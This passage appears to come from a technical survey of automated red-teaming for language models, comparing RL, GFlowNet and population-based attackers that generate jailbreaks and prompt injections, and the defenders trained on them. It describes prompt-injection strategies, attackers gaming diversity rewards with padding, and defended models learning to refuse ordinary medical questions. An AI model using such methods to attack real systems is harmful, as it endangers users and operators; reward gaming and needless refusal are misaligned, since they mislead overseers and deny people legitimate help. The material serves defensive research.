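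The attacker then makes four more attempts at the same goal. Before each one, it gets a message showing whether the last attack worked, with a warning if that attack was too similar to earlier ones and a request for something different. These later attempts also earn a diversity reward, which is 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt, before rescaling.

Beutel and colleagues multiply the rewards, so an attack that scores badly on one of them can't make up for it on another. Suppose exploit A works 90% of the time and exploit B works 60% of the time, and the first attempt used A. If a second attack with A has a diversity of 0.1 and one with B has 0.7, the expected rewards are

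A: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

B: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

The second attempt should use B, even though A works better.

This lets one set of parameters behave in many ways. The goal acts as agent indication, and the earlier attempts let the agents choose in turn, as in the solution to the two-exploit game. Beutel and colleagues tested their attackers at temperature 0, where a model always writes its most probable text, so the same input would always produce the same attack. All the variety in their test results therefore comes from differences in the input.

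Cooperation between attempts is limited because each attempt is credited only with its own reward. The attacker therefore has no incentive to leave good options for later attempts or to plan a whole sequence.

### Comparing style without topic

Attacks on the same goal share a topic, which makes their embeddings similar whatever their style. An attacker could also earn diversity by drifting off the topic. In one version of the method, Beutel and colleagues remove the goal from the comparison. They take the embeddings of all the example attacks in a training batch and find the subspace that these span. They then subtract the part of each attack's embedding φ that lies in this subspace:

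φ_style = φ − φP,

where P is the projection onto the subspace.

Suppose embeddings had three coordinates and the goals differed only in the first. Two attacks with embeddings (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.64. Removing the first coordinate reduces the similarity to 0, because the attacks had only their topic in common. A change of topic would alter only that coordinate, so it would no longer earn any reward. In practice the separation is rough, because the example attacks also have a style, and the subtraction removes some of it.

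### Success against variety

Beutel and colleagues trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives averages over three training runs and ten attempts per goal, and a higher diversity score means more varied attacks. Beutel and colleagues could not use the two older methods for prompt injection because there is no general classifier for whether an injection succeeded.

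| Attacker | Injection: success | Injection: style diversity | Unsafe responses: success | Unsafe responses: style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 2% | 0.78 | 1% | 0.67 |
| Success reward only | not tested | not tested | 96% | 0.05 |
| Curiosity rewards | not tested | not tested | 69% | 0.21 |
| Varied goals, trained on single attempts | 32% | 0.56 | 89% | 0.31 |
| Five attempts, general diversity reward | 42% | 0.50 | 86% | 0.38 |
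| Five attempts, style diversity reward | 35% | 0.62 | 79% | 0.48 |

For unsafe responses, the last attacker has about ten times the style diversity of the one trained on success alone, but its success rate is 17 points lower. This is a good trade-off for a developer who wants to find many kinds of failure, especially since both attackers broke the target on every goal when given ten attempts.

The prompt injection results are noisier. Style diversity varied by up to 0.15 between runs of the same method, which is more than the gap between training on single attempts and training on five. General diversity was between 0.20 and 0.23 for every method, so most of it seems to come from the varied goals.

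The attackers differed more clearly in how their attacks changed from one attempt to the next. Those trained on five attempts wrote increasingly varied attacks over the ten test attempts. The one trained on single attempts did not, although its prompt also included its earlier attacks and an instruction to write something new. In one of the paper's examples, its first and tenth attacks are identical. So this attacker, like some of the agents in cooperative games, had the information it needed to behave differently but had not learned to use it.

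The attackers also ignored many of the goals. For unsafe responses, the success reward was the average of the goal's own test and the score from OpenAI's general moderation classifier. An attack that triggers the classifier but has nothing to do with the goal still earns half the reward, on any of the 5,000 training goals. Judged by the goals' own tests, the attacker trained on single attempts succeeded only 15% of the time, and those trained on five attempts 3%. This problem should not arise in prompt injection, where the goal's test is the only measure of success. In a separate comparison, with one run per version, the goal tests alone hardly increased diversity, while staying close to the example attack increased it much more.

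The comparison with curiosity rewards is weak. The curiosity-rewarded attacker's success rate varied by 42 points between runs, and Beutel and colleagues compared its attacks only with those from the last ten batches. Hong and colleagues compared each attack with all earlier ones, which makes it harder for the attacker to earn a novelty reward by returning to an old attack.

Each diversity reward also did best on its own measure. For unsafe responses, the general reward gave slightly higher general diversity (0.15 against 0.14), and the style reward gave higher style diversity. This confirms that the attackers learned to produce the kind of diversity they were rewarded for. The experiments don't show whether the target's weaknesses were as varied as the embeddings, since they neither count strategies nor train a defender on the attacks.

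### How to earn a diversity reward with one strategy

Beutel and colleagues noticed that their attacker could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, so they penalized length. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, studied this kind of gaming directly. Their attacker, RL-Hammer, trains with GRPO and no KL penalty, so nothing keeps it close to the base model's mix of strategies. It tends to settle on one pattern, sometimes so rigid that a fixed opening and closing around the goal would work as well. Different random seeds led to different strategies, so the targets evidently had more than one weakness.

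Wen and colleagues tried four diversity rewards. The first used BLEU, a measure of word overlap, and the second used BERTScore, which matches words by meaning. The third used embeddings, and the fourth asked GPT-4o-mini to judge how similar the attacks were. The table shows how similar the resulting attacks were, so lower numbers mean more variety.

| Reward added | Word overlap | Embedding similarity | Similarity according to the judge | Success |
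|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| BERTScore | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Embedding | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Judge | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |

Each diversity reward improved the score it targeted, with almost no loss in attack success. But when Wen and colleagues read the attacks, they often found that the strategy hadn't changed. With the BLEU reward, the attacker varied capitalization and wording, but the attacks' embeddings became more similar. With the embedding reward, it put an unrelated question in front of the same core attack.

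Padding works on embeddings for a simple reason. Treat an attack's embedding as the sum of a core with magnitude c, which is the same in every attack, and padding with magnitude p, which is unrelated from one attack to the next. The cosine similarity of two attacks is then

c² / (c² + p²).

This is 1 without padding, 0.5 when the padding is as large as the core, and 0.2 when it is twice as large. Irrelevant text should have much the same effect on real embeddings, even though they are not simple sums.

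The padding also misled the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which gave the attacks from the embedding reward a similarity of 0.01, although a person could see that they shared a strategy. Using a language model to compare attacks therefore doesn't always prevent gaming. The success rates suggest that the target in this experiment was Llama-3.1-8B, the easiest model in the paper to attack. Padding might lower an attacker's success rate more against a stronger target.

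Rewards of this kind are still in use. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) penalises its attacker for similarity on the same two measures that Hong and colleagues used. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* instead bases its diversity reward on the goals of red-teaming, such as covering different attack styles and kinds of harm.

### PIPETTE's strategy dictionary

PIPETTE (He et al.) compares explanations of how attacks work instead of the attacks' text. Two attacks on the same task may look similar only because they mention the same email address, and one attack may combine several strategies. PIPETTE therefore breaks each successful attack into parts.

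A small language model reads the attack and writes one or more records. Each record names a strategy, quotes the relevant words, and explains in general terms how they divert the agent from its task. An embedding model turns the explanation into a vector x. A technique called sparse dictionary learning then looks for 32 vectors, d₁ to d₃₂, that can rebuild all the explanations in the collection:

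x ≈ γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + … + γ₃₂d₃₂.

"Sparse" means that most of the weights γ for any one explanation should be zero. Each vector stands for a reusable strategy, which a language model names and describes. One of the paper's examples is pretending that the current task is finished and then resetting the agent's instructions.

For a new attack, the method finds the five dictionary strategies that contribute most to explaining it. A larger language model, the grader, then rates from 1 to 5 how completely these strategies account for the attack. He and colleagues call this rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1, the explainability score. An attack that puts a familiar strategy in new words should score close to 1, and one whose strategy is missing from the dictionary should score close to 0.

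### Stalled coverage

He and colleagues first used the score to examine RL-Hammer and the attacker from *PISmith* (2026). For each attacker, they built nine dictionaries from its successful attacks, each adding the successes from another 25 training steps. They then measured how well each dictionary explained ChatInject, other researchers' set of attacks that imitate chat formatting.

The score should keep rising as long as an attacker keeps finding relevant strategies. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's score stayed flat or drifted down after the second dictionary.

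The downward drift reveals a problem with the measure, because the true coverage of a growing collection of attacks cannot fall. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies may dominate the dictionary, which has room for only 32 entries. In that case, an attacker could score low even if it had found rare strategies, because the repeats would leave no room for them. This would still be a form of narrowing, but a milder one than never finding those strategies.

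The paper doesn't specify whether its RL-Hammer runs used any of the optional diversity rewards, so the direct evidence that attackers game those rewards comes from Wen and colleagues. In addition, He and colleagues estimate how little the attackers' collections cover.

### A reward for strategies not yet covered

PIPETTE's own attacker earns an extra reward of

success × (1 − explainability score),

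where success is 1 or 0. A failed attack earns nothing for novelty, so the attacker can't benefit from writing nonsense.

GRPO compares six attempts at each task, and He and colleagues, like AdvGRPO's developers, normalise each reward separately before adding them. The weights are 1 for success and 0.5 for coverage. Suppose four of the six attacks succeed, and three of those use a known strategy while the fourth uses a new one. The new attack gets an advantage of 1.83, each familiar success gets 0.48, and each failure gets −1.64. (There is also a small reward for format, which makes no difference if all six attacks follow the format.)

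The coverage reward matters most when all six attacks succeed, because a reward for success alone would then give the attacker nothing to learn from. With the coverage reward, the new strategy gets 1.12 and the five familiar ones get −0.22 each, so training still favors the new strategy.

He and colleagues rebuild the dictionary every 25 steps. An attacker facing a fixed dictionary could find one strategy missing from it and repeat that strategy for the rest of training. They keep the old records when they add new ones, because if the dictionary held only recent attacks, the attacker could go back to strategies that had dropped out of it. The new records come from attacks that scored below 0.5.

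As with curiosity rewards, the reward depends on earlier attacks but the attacker's input doesn't include them, so an attacker could use one strategy for 25 steps and switch when the dictionary changes. This hardly matters to He and colleagues, who train their defender on every successful attack from all 250 steps, but it would matter to anyone reusing the trained attacker.

### Better defenders, for several possible reasons

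On Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE's attacker broke slightly more of its 560 training tasks than PISmith did (70.5% vs. 68.8%), and on Llama-3.1-8B it broke many more (41.1% vs. 27.3%). Its dictionaries also explained the ChatInject attacks better, with scores of about 0.60 and 0.77.

The more important test is how well its attacks train a defender. He and colleagues trained defenders on each collection, both with reinforcement learning and with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates its own behaviour from before the injection. They then attacked the defenders with ChatInject and two search methods, TAP and a genetic search, both of which use a language model to rewrite an attack up to about 250 times. The table shows the highest of the three attack success rates, so lower is better.

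| Defender and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PIPETTE's attacks produced the best defender in all four rows. But the test had only 40 tasks, so each task is worth 2.5 points, and PIPETTE's lead over the better of the other two methods was three to six tasks. The rows are also not independent, because both defenders of each model trained on the same collections. RL-Hammer and PISmith differ by only one or two tasks in three of the rows. The exception is the large gap in the first row, which the opening section cited.

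It is also hard to attribute PIPETTE's results to the coverage reward in particular, because PIPETTE's collections are larger than the others and the attackers sampled tasks differently. At each training step, PIPETTE's attacker made six attempts at each of 12 tasks, while RL-Hammer's made 32 at each of four and PISmith's made 16 at each of four. Over 250 steps, PIPETTE's attacker would have trained on the average task more than five times, and the others less than twice. Training on more tasks could by itself produce more successes and a more varied collection.

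Running PIPETTE's attacker without the coverage reward would test this, but the PIPETTE paper reports no such run. Its ablation removes parts of the defender's training and keeps the attack data fixed. ChatInject succeeded 46.2% of the time against the original Qwen3-4B, 3.6% after training with a simple outcome reward, 2.4% with added reasoning about untrusted instructions, and 1.4% with a further reward for individual tokens. The original agent completed 61.9% of ordinary tasks, and the three trained versions completed 59.8%, 60.8% and 64.9%. In percentage points, the two additions to the outcome reward raised task completion more than they lowered attack success.

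The complete system also worked well on larger models. The genetic search broke Qwen3.6-27B on 70% of tasks before training and 5% after, and GPT-OSS-20B on 92.5% before and 10% after. These results reflect both the attack data and the improved defender training, so they are little evidence about the attacker itself.

### Weaknesses that the dictionary cannot describe

Unlike a fixed list of techniques, a strategy dictionary can include a strategy nobody thought of in advance. But the language model has to put the strategy into words, and the coverage reward depends entirely on that description.

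Suppose an agent distrusts instructions in emails but follows the same instructions in calendar entries. The attack's wording may be identical, and the explanations omit task details by design, so the dictionary would count the calendar attack as a repeat. The attacker would still earn a reward for success, but none for coverage. PIPETTE might well find this weakness anyway because it trains on many tasks, but the strategy reward would not help.

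The opposite error is to count one strategy as two. The grader divides a strategy into critical components, weighted 2, and minor ones, weighted 1. If the dictionary covers both critical components and one of two minor ones, the covered share is 5/6. Under the grader's instructions, this gets a rating of 3, which becomes a score of 0.5 if the rescaling is even. The attack then earns half the full coverage reward for a new minor detail. A score of exactly 0.5 also doesn't qualify the attack for the next dictionary, so it can keep earning that reward.

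Separate normalisation makes small rewards of this kind matter more. If only one of six attempts earns a coverage reward, its coverage advantage is 2.24 before weighting, whether the reward was 1 or 0.05. The incentive disappears once all six attempts use the same trick, but by then the attacker has learned it. Padding could have a similar effect if the small model mistakes it for a second strategy, since the score is an average over an attack's records. This possible weakness has not been observed. He and colleagues have not validated the grader against human labels, so it is unclear how often it makes either mistake.

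The ChatInject scores cannot resolve this question. The attacks come from outside PIPETTE, but the score for how well a dictionary covers them depends on the same kind of explanations and the same grader as the reward. A weakness that the explanations leave out would be missing from both the reward and the score.

The success rates against trained defenders are better evidence, because they don't involve the dictionary. TAP and the genetic search can rewrite attacks freely, and they succeeded less often after the defenders were trained on PIPETTE's collection. But the searches used a 4-billion-parameter attacker from the Qwen family, and the models that wrote and graded PIPETTE's explanations came from the same family. Related models may overlook the same strategies. The 40 test tasks were also ones on which standard attacks had already broken the original Qwen3-4B, so they are poorly suited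 to revealing unfamiliar weaknesses.

A direct test would be to plant weaknesses in a target. Some would differ in ways that the explanations describe, and others only in ways that the explanations leave out, such as which tool returned the text. If the coverage reward helped an attacker find more of the first kind but not the second, the representation would be limiting what the attacker finds. If the reward helped with both, the search for new strategies would be leading the attacker to weaknesses that the dictionary cannot describe.

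## Training one attacker on attacks collected over several rounds

PIPETTE and the other attackers so far are all trained to maximise reward, so a developer who wants variety has to build it into the reward. A generative flow network (GFlowNet) instead learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. For two attacks that score 0.6 and 0.5, it is trained to use the first 55% of the time and the second 45%, whereas an attacker that maximised its average score would use only the first.

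The attacker's task also differs in this line of work because the attacker isn't given a goal. It writes a short prompt, often a single plain question, and a classifier judges whether the exchange with the target was harmful. Variety therefore mostly means a range of harmful topics rather than different ways of pursuing the same goal.

### The training objective

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, first applied GFlowNets to red-teaming. Let R(x) be the reward for attack x, and let Z be the sum of the rewards of all possible texts. The policy should then give x the probability R(x)/Z. Training minimises

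(log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²,

which is zero when p(x) has exactly that value.

Suppose the only attacks are the two that score 0.6 and 0.5, so Z is 1.1, and the policy currently uses the first 90% of the time. The expression in brackets is log(1.1 × 0.9/0.6) = 0.50 for the first attack and log(1.1 × 0.1/0.5) = −1.51 for the second. Training therefore lowers the probability of the first attack, even though it scores higher, and raises the probability of the second.

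This objective, called trajectory balance, can also train the attacker on any text, no matter which policy generated it or when, so the attacker can keep learning from old attacks stored in a replay buffer. Methods such as PPO need newly generated attacks.

The evenness of the mix depends on how the reward is scaled. Lee and colleagues raise the classifier's score to the power 1/β and multiply the result by a power of the base model's probability for the text, which keeps the attacks readable. If the base model assigns both attacks the same probability, β = 1 gives the 55-to-45 split. With β = 0.1 the split is 86 to 14, and with β = 0.01 the first attack makes up nearly all of the mix.

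With the slightly different reward in *Active Attacks*, the ideal mix is exactly the best policy under a KL penalty, which is given by the formula in the section on Tava's experiments. So the target policy of a GFlowNet isn't necessarily more varied than that of ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The hope is that GFlowNet training gets closer to that policy without collapsing.

The proportions also apply to individual texts, not to strategies or topics. If topic A has 1,000 working prompts and topic B has ten, all with the same reward, topic A gets 99% of the attacks.

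### A second training on the saved attacks

Lee and colleagues found that a GFlowNet alone did poorly against targets with safety training, where few prompts receive any reward, and that β was hard to set, so they added a second stage. They saved the prompts from GFlowNet training that passed thresholds for harmfulness and fluency, then went back to the initial model and trained it to imitate them. Against Gemma-2b-it, a small model from 2024, this raised the success rate from 11.6% to 85.2%. With Llama-2-7b-chat as the target, the second stage took only two hours, after nearly 42 hours for the first.

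The second stage gives every saved prompt equal weight, so the reward only determines which attacks are saved. The attacks that score 0.6 and 0.5 count the same once both have passed the threshold. The finished attacker therefore no longer samples in proportion to reward, and its mix of attacks depends on which prompts the search generated.

The approach is still in use. At the telecoms company Turkcell, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues train GFlowNet attackers in English and Turkish (*Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, 2026).

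### Stable-GFlowNet removes Z

Summing the rewards of all possible texts is infeasible, so training estimates Z as one more adjustable number. Suppose the policy in the example is already right, but the estimate of Z is twice the true value. The expression in brackets is then log 2 for both attacks, and training lowers the probability of every attack in the batch, although none needs correcting. If the estimate is too low, training raises all their probabilities, which reinforces the attacks the attacker already writes. These errors cancel on average over attacks freshly sampled from the current policy, but not in a small batch, and not necessarily for attacks from a replay buffer.

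*Stable-GFlowNet*, from KAIST and Naver and presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, blames this estimate for much of the instability in earlier training. Its contrastive objective compares two attacks at a time:

(log [p(x₁)/p(x₂)] − log [R(x₁)/R(x₂)])².

Z is the same for both attacks, so it cancels. In the example, the ratio of the probabilities should be 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, but the policy that uses the first attack 90% of the time has a ratio of 9. The best policy stays the same because the objective, averaged over pairs, is twice the variance of log p(x) − log R(x), which is zero only if the probabilities are proportional to the rewards.

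Rewards are noisy because the target can answer the same attack differently each time, and comparing two attacks combines the noise in both rewards. The method therefore ignores a pair if the two rewards are too close. With the paper's listed threshold, one reward must be at least 1.65 times the other, so training would never directly compare attacks that score 0.6 and 0.5. It can still learn the right ratio between them through a third attack. If the third scores 0.2, the first two should be 3 and 2.5 times as probable as the third, which again makes the first 1.2 times as probable as the second. The paper proves that the best policy is unchanged as long as chains of compared pairs connect all the attacks.

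The method also handles nonsense text differently. Toxicity classifiers tend to give nonsense a score of 0.2 or 0.3, and there is a lot of possible nonsense. If a million nonsense texts score 0.2 and a thousand real attacks score 0.9, less than 0.5% of the texts drawn by proportional sampling will be real attacks. Multiplying the reward by the text's probability under the base model solves this, but it also keeps the attacker close to what the base model would write. Stable-GFlowNet instead uses the seven least probable tokens in each text. If they are too improbable on average, the text gets almost no reward. Otherwise, its reward is unchanged.

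The next table shows results against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, averaged over three runs of 1,024 attacks. "Distinct attacks" counts groups of successful attacks with similar embeddings. The last two columns give success rates against copies of the target that had learned to refuse one method's attacks.

| Attacker | Success rate | Distinct attacks | Against GFlowNet's defence | Against Stable-GFlowNet's defence |
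|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 | 4.7% | 0.03% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 | 22.5% | 0.75% |

The three attackers have almost the same success rate but very different ranges. Stable-GFlowNet's success rate was still 93.6% when a different classifier judged the attacks, so the attacker had not just learned the quirks of the first classifier.

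The contrastive objective accounts for only part of the gain. With the old objective, the new treatment of nonsense alone raised the number of distinct attacks from 14 to 67. Switching to the contrastive objective raised it to 108, and ignoring close pairs raised it to 121. Comparing each attack with the batch's mean or median instead of with one other attack gave 106 and 110, respectively. According to the paper, any reasonable way of avoiding Z helps about equally, and the main advantage of pairs is that training can ignore the close ones.

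### Active Attacks, round by round

Even a stable GFlowNet rarely samples weaknesses that earn little reward. Active Attacks, also presented at ICML in 2026, keeps changing the target model until those weaknesses are the most rewarding ones left.

1. Search. The attacker trains as a GFlowNet against the current target for 1,000 steps. Successful attacks go into a permanent pool.
2. Defence. The target writes a refusal for every attack in the pool and then trains to give those refusals.
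3. Restart. The attacker returns to its initial parameters. Its replay buffer is emptied, but the pool stays.
4. Repetition. Training lasts 5,000 steps, which makes five searches with four target updates between them.
5. Final attacker. A fresh copy of the attacker trains to imitate the attacks from all five searches, as in Lee and colleagues' second stage.

An invented example shows why this should help. Suppose attacks on topics A, B and C score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the base model writes about all three equally often. With the paper's version of the reward and its β of 0.1, the probability of an attack is proportional to e^(score/0.1), so topic A gets 95% of the attacks, B gets 4.7% and C gets 0.2%. If the target learns to resist A completely, B's share rises to 95% and C's to 4.7%. Once the target also resists B, C gets 91%.

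This assumes that each update teaches the target to resist attacks on one topic and changes nothing else. If the target only memorised the prompts, the attacker could return to topic A with new wording, and if it learned to refuse everything, later searches would find nothing.

Tava's attackers also faced a target that kept learning, but their attacks still became less diverse. Two differences from *Active Attacks* might explain this. Tava's defender updates were small and never really closed the exploit the attacker used most, whereas an update in *Active Attacks* takes 200 steps with batches of 1,024. Tava's attacker also kept its learned behaviour from one iteration to the next, while a restart erases that behaviour. *Active Attacks* doesn't test the restart separately, so it is unclear how much the restart contributes.

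Diversity increased with each round and levelled off after five. On the smallest target, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the final attacker's prompts covered six of the classifier's 11 categories of harm. The paper's examples from an ordinary GFlowNet are all about finding out where someone is or lives. Both methods had the same number of steps, so the rounds did not require more searching. Updating the target added 1 hour 18 minutes (5.8%) to 22.5 hours of training.

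### The cross-attack test

The cross-attack test in *Active Attacks* is the held-out test from the opening section, run in both directions between Active Attacks and an ordinary GFlowNet. The table shows success rates averaged over three runs.

| Target | Active Attacks against GFlowNet's defence | GFlowNet against Active Attacks' defence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.3% | 0.07% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.8% | 0.00% |
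| Gemma-3-4B | 26.2% | 0.65% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.3% | 0.26% |

The abstract of *Active Attacks* describes the first row as an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%, a gain of more than 400 times, but the two figures come from opposite directions of the test, not from before and after a change. The ratio is also unreliable, because 0.07% is only about two successes in total if each run used 1,024 prompts. The same ratio would be 40 for Gemma and is undefined for Llama. The first column is uncertain too, with standard deviations between 7 and 37 points. Still, the difference is large and in the same direction on all four targets, which is decent evidence that the pool covers nearly everything the GFlowNet found and a good deal more.

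A developer who compared only success rates would have wrongly chosen the GFlowNet over Active Attacks. Against undefended targets, the GFlowNet's attacks succeeded 96.6% of the time on average, compared with 88.8% for Active Attacks.

Some of the extra coverage may be of little use, because the classifier determines what counts as a weakness. One of the paper's example attacks is a question about how doctors treat tetanus, which the classifier labelled "specialized advice". Since the defence pairs every attack with a refusal, a target trained on such prompts learns to refuse ordinary medical questions. That would lower attack success rates without making the target safer. Both GFlowNet papers checked that their defended models kept their general abilities, but only on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, which wouldn't reveal unnecessary refusals.

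It is not clear which of the two improved methods is better. Their advantages over an ordinary GFlowNet look similar on the same small Qwen target, but *Stable-GFlowNet* did not include Active Attacks in its comparison, and the papers used different versions of the classifier. The methods could also be combined by using the contrastive objective in each Active Attacks search.

### What a pool preserves

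Pooling keeps the attacks an attacker has found, even if its policy later stops producing them. If one search finds attacks on topic A and the next finds attacks on topic B, the pool contains both, even if neither attacker can produce the other's attacks.

The pool can contain only attacks that at least one contributor found. Lee and colleagues tried filling theirs with an attacker that earned curiosity rewards, like Hong and colleagues', instead of a GFlowNet. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the GFlowNet had supplied 9,021 prompts, but the curiosity-rewarded attacker never wrote one that passed the thresholds, so there was nothing to train on.

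Repeated rounds only partly fix this. All five searches in Active Attacks start from the same model and use the same classifier, so every round will miss any kind of harm that the classifier fails to detect. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, none of the methods produced an attack that the classifier labelled as a sex-related crime. The paper suggests that the classifier may have labelled such attacks as violent crimes, in which case the methods did find them.

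A model trained to imitate a pool of attacks will also mostly write the common types. Suppose the pool contains 900 attacks of type A, 90 of type B and 10 of type C. A model that imitates it perfectly would write them 90%, 9% and 1% of the time. Weighting every prompt equally, as Lee and colleagues do in their second stage, doesn't change this, because type A still gets 90% of the total weight.

The remedy is to divide each attack's weight by the number of attacks of its type, which gives each type a third of the total. Each C attack then counts 90 times as much as each A attack. One cost is that somebody has to label the types, with all the difficulties described in the opening section. Another is that a third of the training depends on ten texts, which the model may simply memorise. A standard measure of how much information a weighted sample carries is

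(Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is the weight of each item. For the balanced pool this is about 80, so its 1,000 attacks are worth roughly 80 equally weighted ones.

Excluding near-duplicates is a cruder remedy that needs no labels. *Stable-GFlowNet* adds an attack to its replay buffer only if the attack's embedding is not too similar to those already there. Collecting attacks over several rounds also helps, because once the target resists A, no more A attacks enter the pool. But the attacker faces the weakest target in the first round, so that round may well add more attacks than later ones, and its topics would still be over-represented.

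When storage is limited, the rule for deleting attacks also matters. Lee and colleagues' buffer drops the attacks with the lowest reward, so it can lose those that expose the hardest weaknesses. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025), in which 2 to 62 parallel searchers feed one learner, drops the oldest attacks, so it can lose early discoveries. In its experiments, a smaller buffer and more training on recent attacks favoured reward over diversity.

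### From the pool to a policy

A policy trained on a pool of attacks can fail to generate rare ones that the pool still contains. Active Attacks trains its defended target on 1,024 prompts sampled from the final attacker, not on the pool. If a type of attack makes up 0.1% of that attacker's output, the chance that the sample contains none of it is 0.999^1024, or about 36%. A developer could avoid this by training the target on the pool directly, or on a sample that includes every known type. But the policy can generate new attacks similar to the stored ones, so training on both sources could be useful.

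A pool is also easier than a policy to adapt to another target. Lee and colleagues took the prompts that their search had generated against Gemma-2b-it, tested them on five other models, and repeated only the second stage for each model, using the prompts that worked on it. The adapted attackers succeeded more often than the original attacker on the same models, without a new search. Failed attacks are also worth storing for this purpose, because an attack that fails on one target may work on the next. The permanent pool in Active Attacks, however, keeps only successes.

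### Pooling the work of different attackers

The attack pools described so far come from one kind of attacker, restarted or run in parallel. Attackers that work in different ways should share fewer blind spots, but there is little evidence about training a single attacker on their combined transcripts.

The closest example is *KDA*, by Liang, Chan and colleagues (2025). They collected 50 successful attacks from each of three published attackers (AutoDAN, PAIR and GPTFuzzer) on each of four targets, for a total of 600. They also had GPT-4o write another 200 that mixed the three styles. They then fine-tuned one model, Vicuna-13B, on 80% of this collection and used the rest for validation.

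Taking equal numbers of attacks from each attacker keeps the most productive one from dominating, at least by count. Each training example also has a style label, which works much like agent indication. The finished attacker takes a style as part of its input, so its user can ask for a rare style directly instead of waiting for it to come up by chance.

With up to 120 attempts per goal, the combined attacker broke Llama 2 7B Chat on 88.5% of HarmBench's standard goals. In HarmBench's own published tests, PAIR succeeded on 7.5% and AutoDAN on 0.5%, but those tests may have allowed fewer attempts. If all goals were equally difficult, a success rate of 1.8% per attempt would produce 88.5% in 120 attempts.

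Liang and colleagues credit the mixture of styles for both the success and the diversity of the attacks. But they measure diversity by topics and vocabulary, so it is hard to tell whether the model kept all three attackers' strategies or mainly their phrasing. They also offer a setting that chooses styles by how often each has succeeded. This should reduce the number of attempts needed to break one target, but it shifts attacks back towards whichever style already works best.

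## Several attackers with separate parameters

KDA trains a single model on the transcripts of three published attackers. A developer could instead keep several attackers and run them side by side. Because these attackers have separate parameters, updating one can't disturb what another has learned, and one can keep using a rare strategy after the rest have dropped it.

Separate parameters don't by themselves push the attackers to differ, though. Copies that start from the same base model, earn the same reward for success and face the same target can differ only by chance. Some researchers rely on that chance, and others add pressure to differ.

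### Robots that trained against one adversary

The most careful test of relying on chance comes from simulated robots. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained robots to walk while a learned adversary disturbed their movements. In their example, if the adversary's wind always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may topple once the wind stops. A steady wind from an unpredictable direction would train the robot better, but the usual adversary in robotics can't produce one. It draws each push from a bell curve around a single average, so widening the curve only adds gusts that cancel out over time.

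The method keeps several adversaries with different random starting parameters and picks one at random for each simulated walk. Each adversary learns only from its own walks, and none receives a reward for differing from the others. If the robot becomes good at resisting one adversary, another can do better by pushing in a new direction.

Vinitsky and colleagues then swapped adversaries between training runs. Robots trained against one adversary did well against it but far worse against adversaries from other runs, while robots trained against three coped with their own adversaries and those from other runs. Weak adversaries could produce the same pattern, so the researchers also tested the robots with altered friction and no adversaries. The table shows the average reward over ten training runs.

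| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Adding adversaries helped a great deal in Hopper and made almost no difference in Ant. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) found a similar benefit in two simple environments. A new attacker tended to need more training to exploit an agent that had trained against more opponents.

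The wind argument applies only partly to language models. A language model can give half its probability to exploit A and half to exploit B, which a bell curve can't do. Vinitsky and colleagues ask whether several adversaries would still help if a single adversary had a source of randomness in its input. The swap test applies more directly, because a defender that resists its own attacker may still fail against an attacker from another run.

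### One iteration of the red-teaming game

*Red Teaming Game* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) builds populations of both attackers and defenders. Its models have only 3 billion parameters and are long out of date, so the method is now more interesting than the success rates. Each dialogue has three rounds. The first attack comes from a human-written dataset, and the attacker writes the other two. A toxicity model scores every answer, and answers that score above zero count as harmful.

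The process starts with one attacker and one defender, and each iteration adds one of each.

1. Payoffs. Every attacker plays every defender, and the average scores go into a table.
2. Mixture. A solver uses the table to choose how often each side should use each of its members.
3. New attacker. A fresh copy of the original attacker trains with PPO against defenders drawn from the defenders' mixture.
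4. New defender. A new defender trains in the same way against the attackers' mixture.
5. Growth. Both join their populations, and the next iteration begins.

Extending the earlier co-training example shows how this can produce a new strategy. Exploits A and B again work 90% and 60% of the time, but now one attacker uses only A and another only B, while one defender blocks only A and another only B. At equilibrium, both attackers succeed 36% of the time, so a new attacker gains nothing by copying either one. It does better if it finds an exploit C that works 50% of the time against both defenders.

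The old attackers stay in the population, although C would now replace them in the attackers' mixture. If a later defender learned to block C but no longer blocked A, the solver could return A to the mixture without any new search. A single attacker that had switched to C might have to rediscover A.

The process is supposed to approach an approximate Nash equilibrium, a pair of mixtures from which neither side can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its own. Exploitability measures the distance from an exact equilibrium:

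exploitability = (attackers' possible gain) + (defenders' possible gain).

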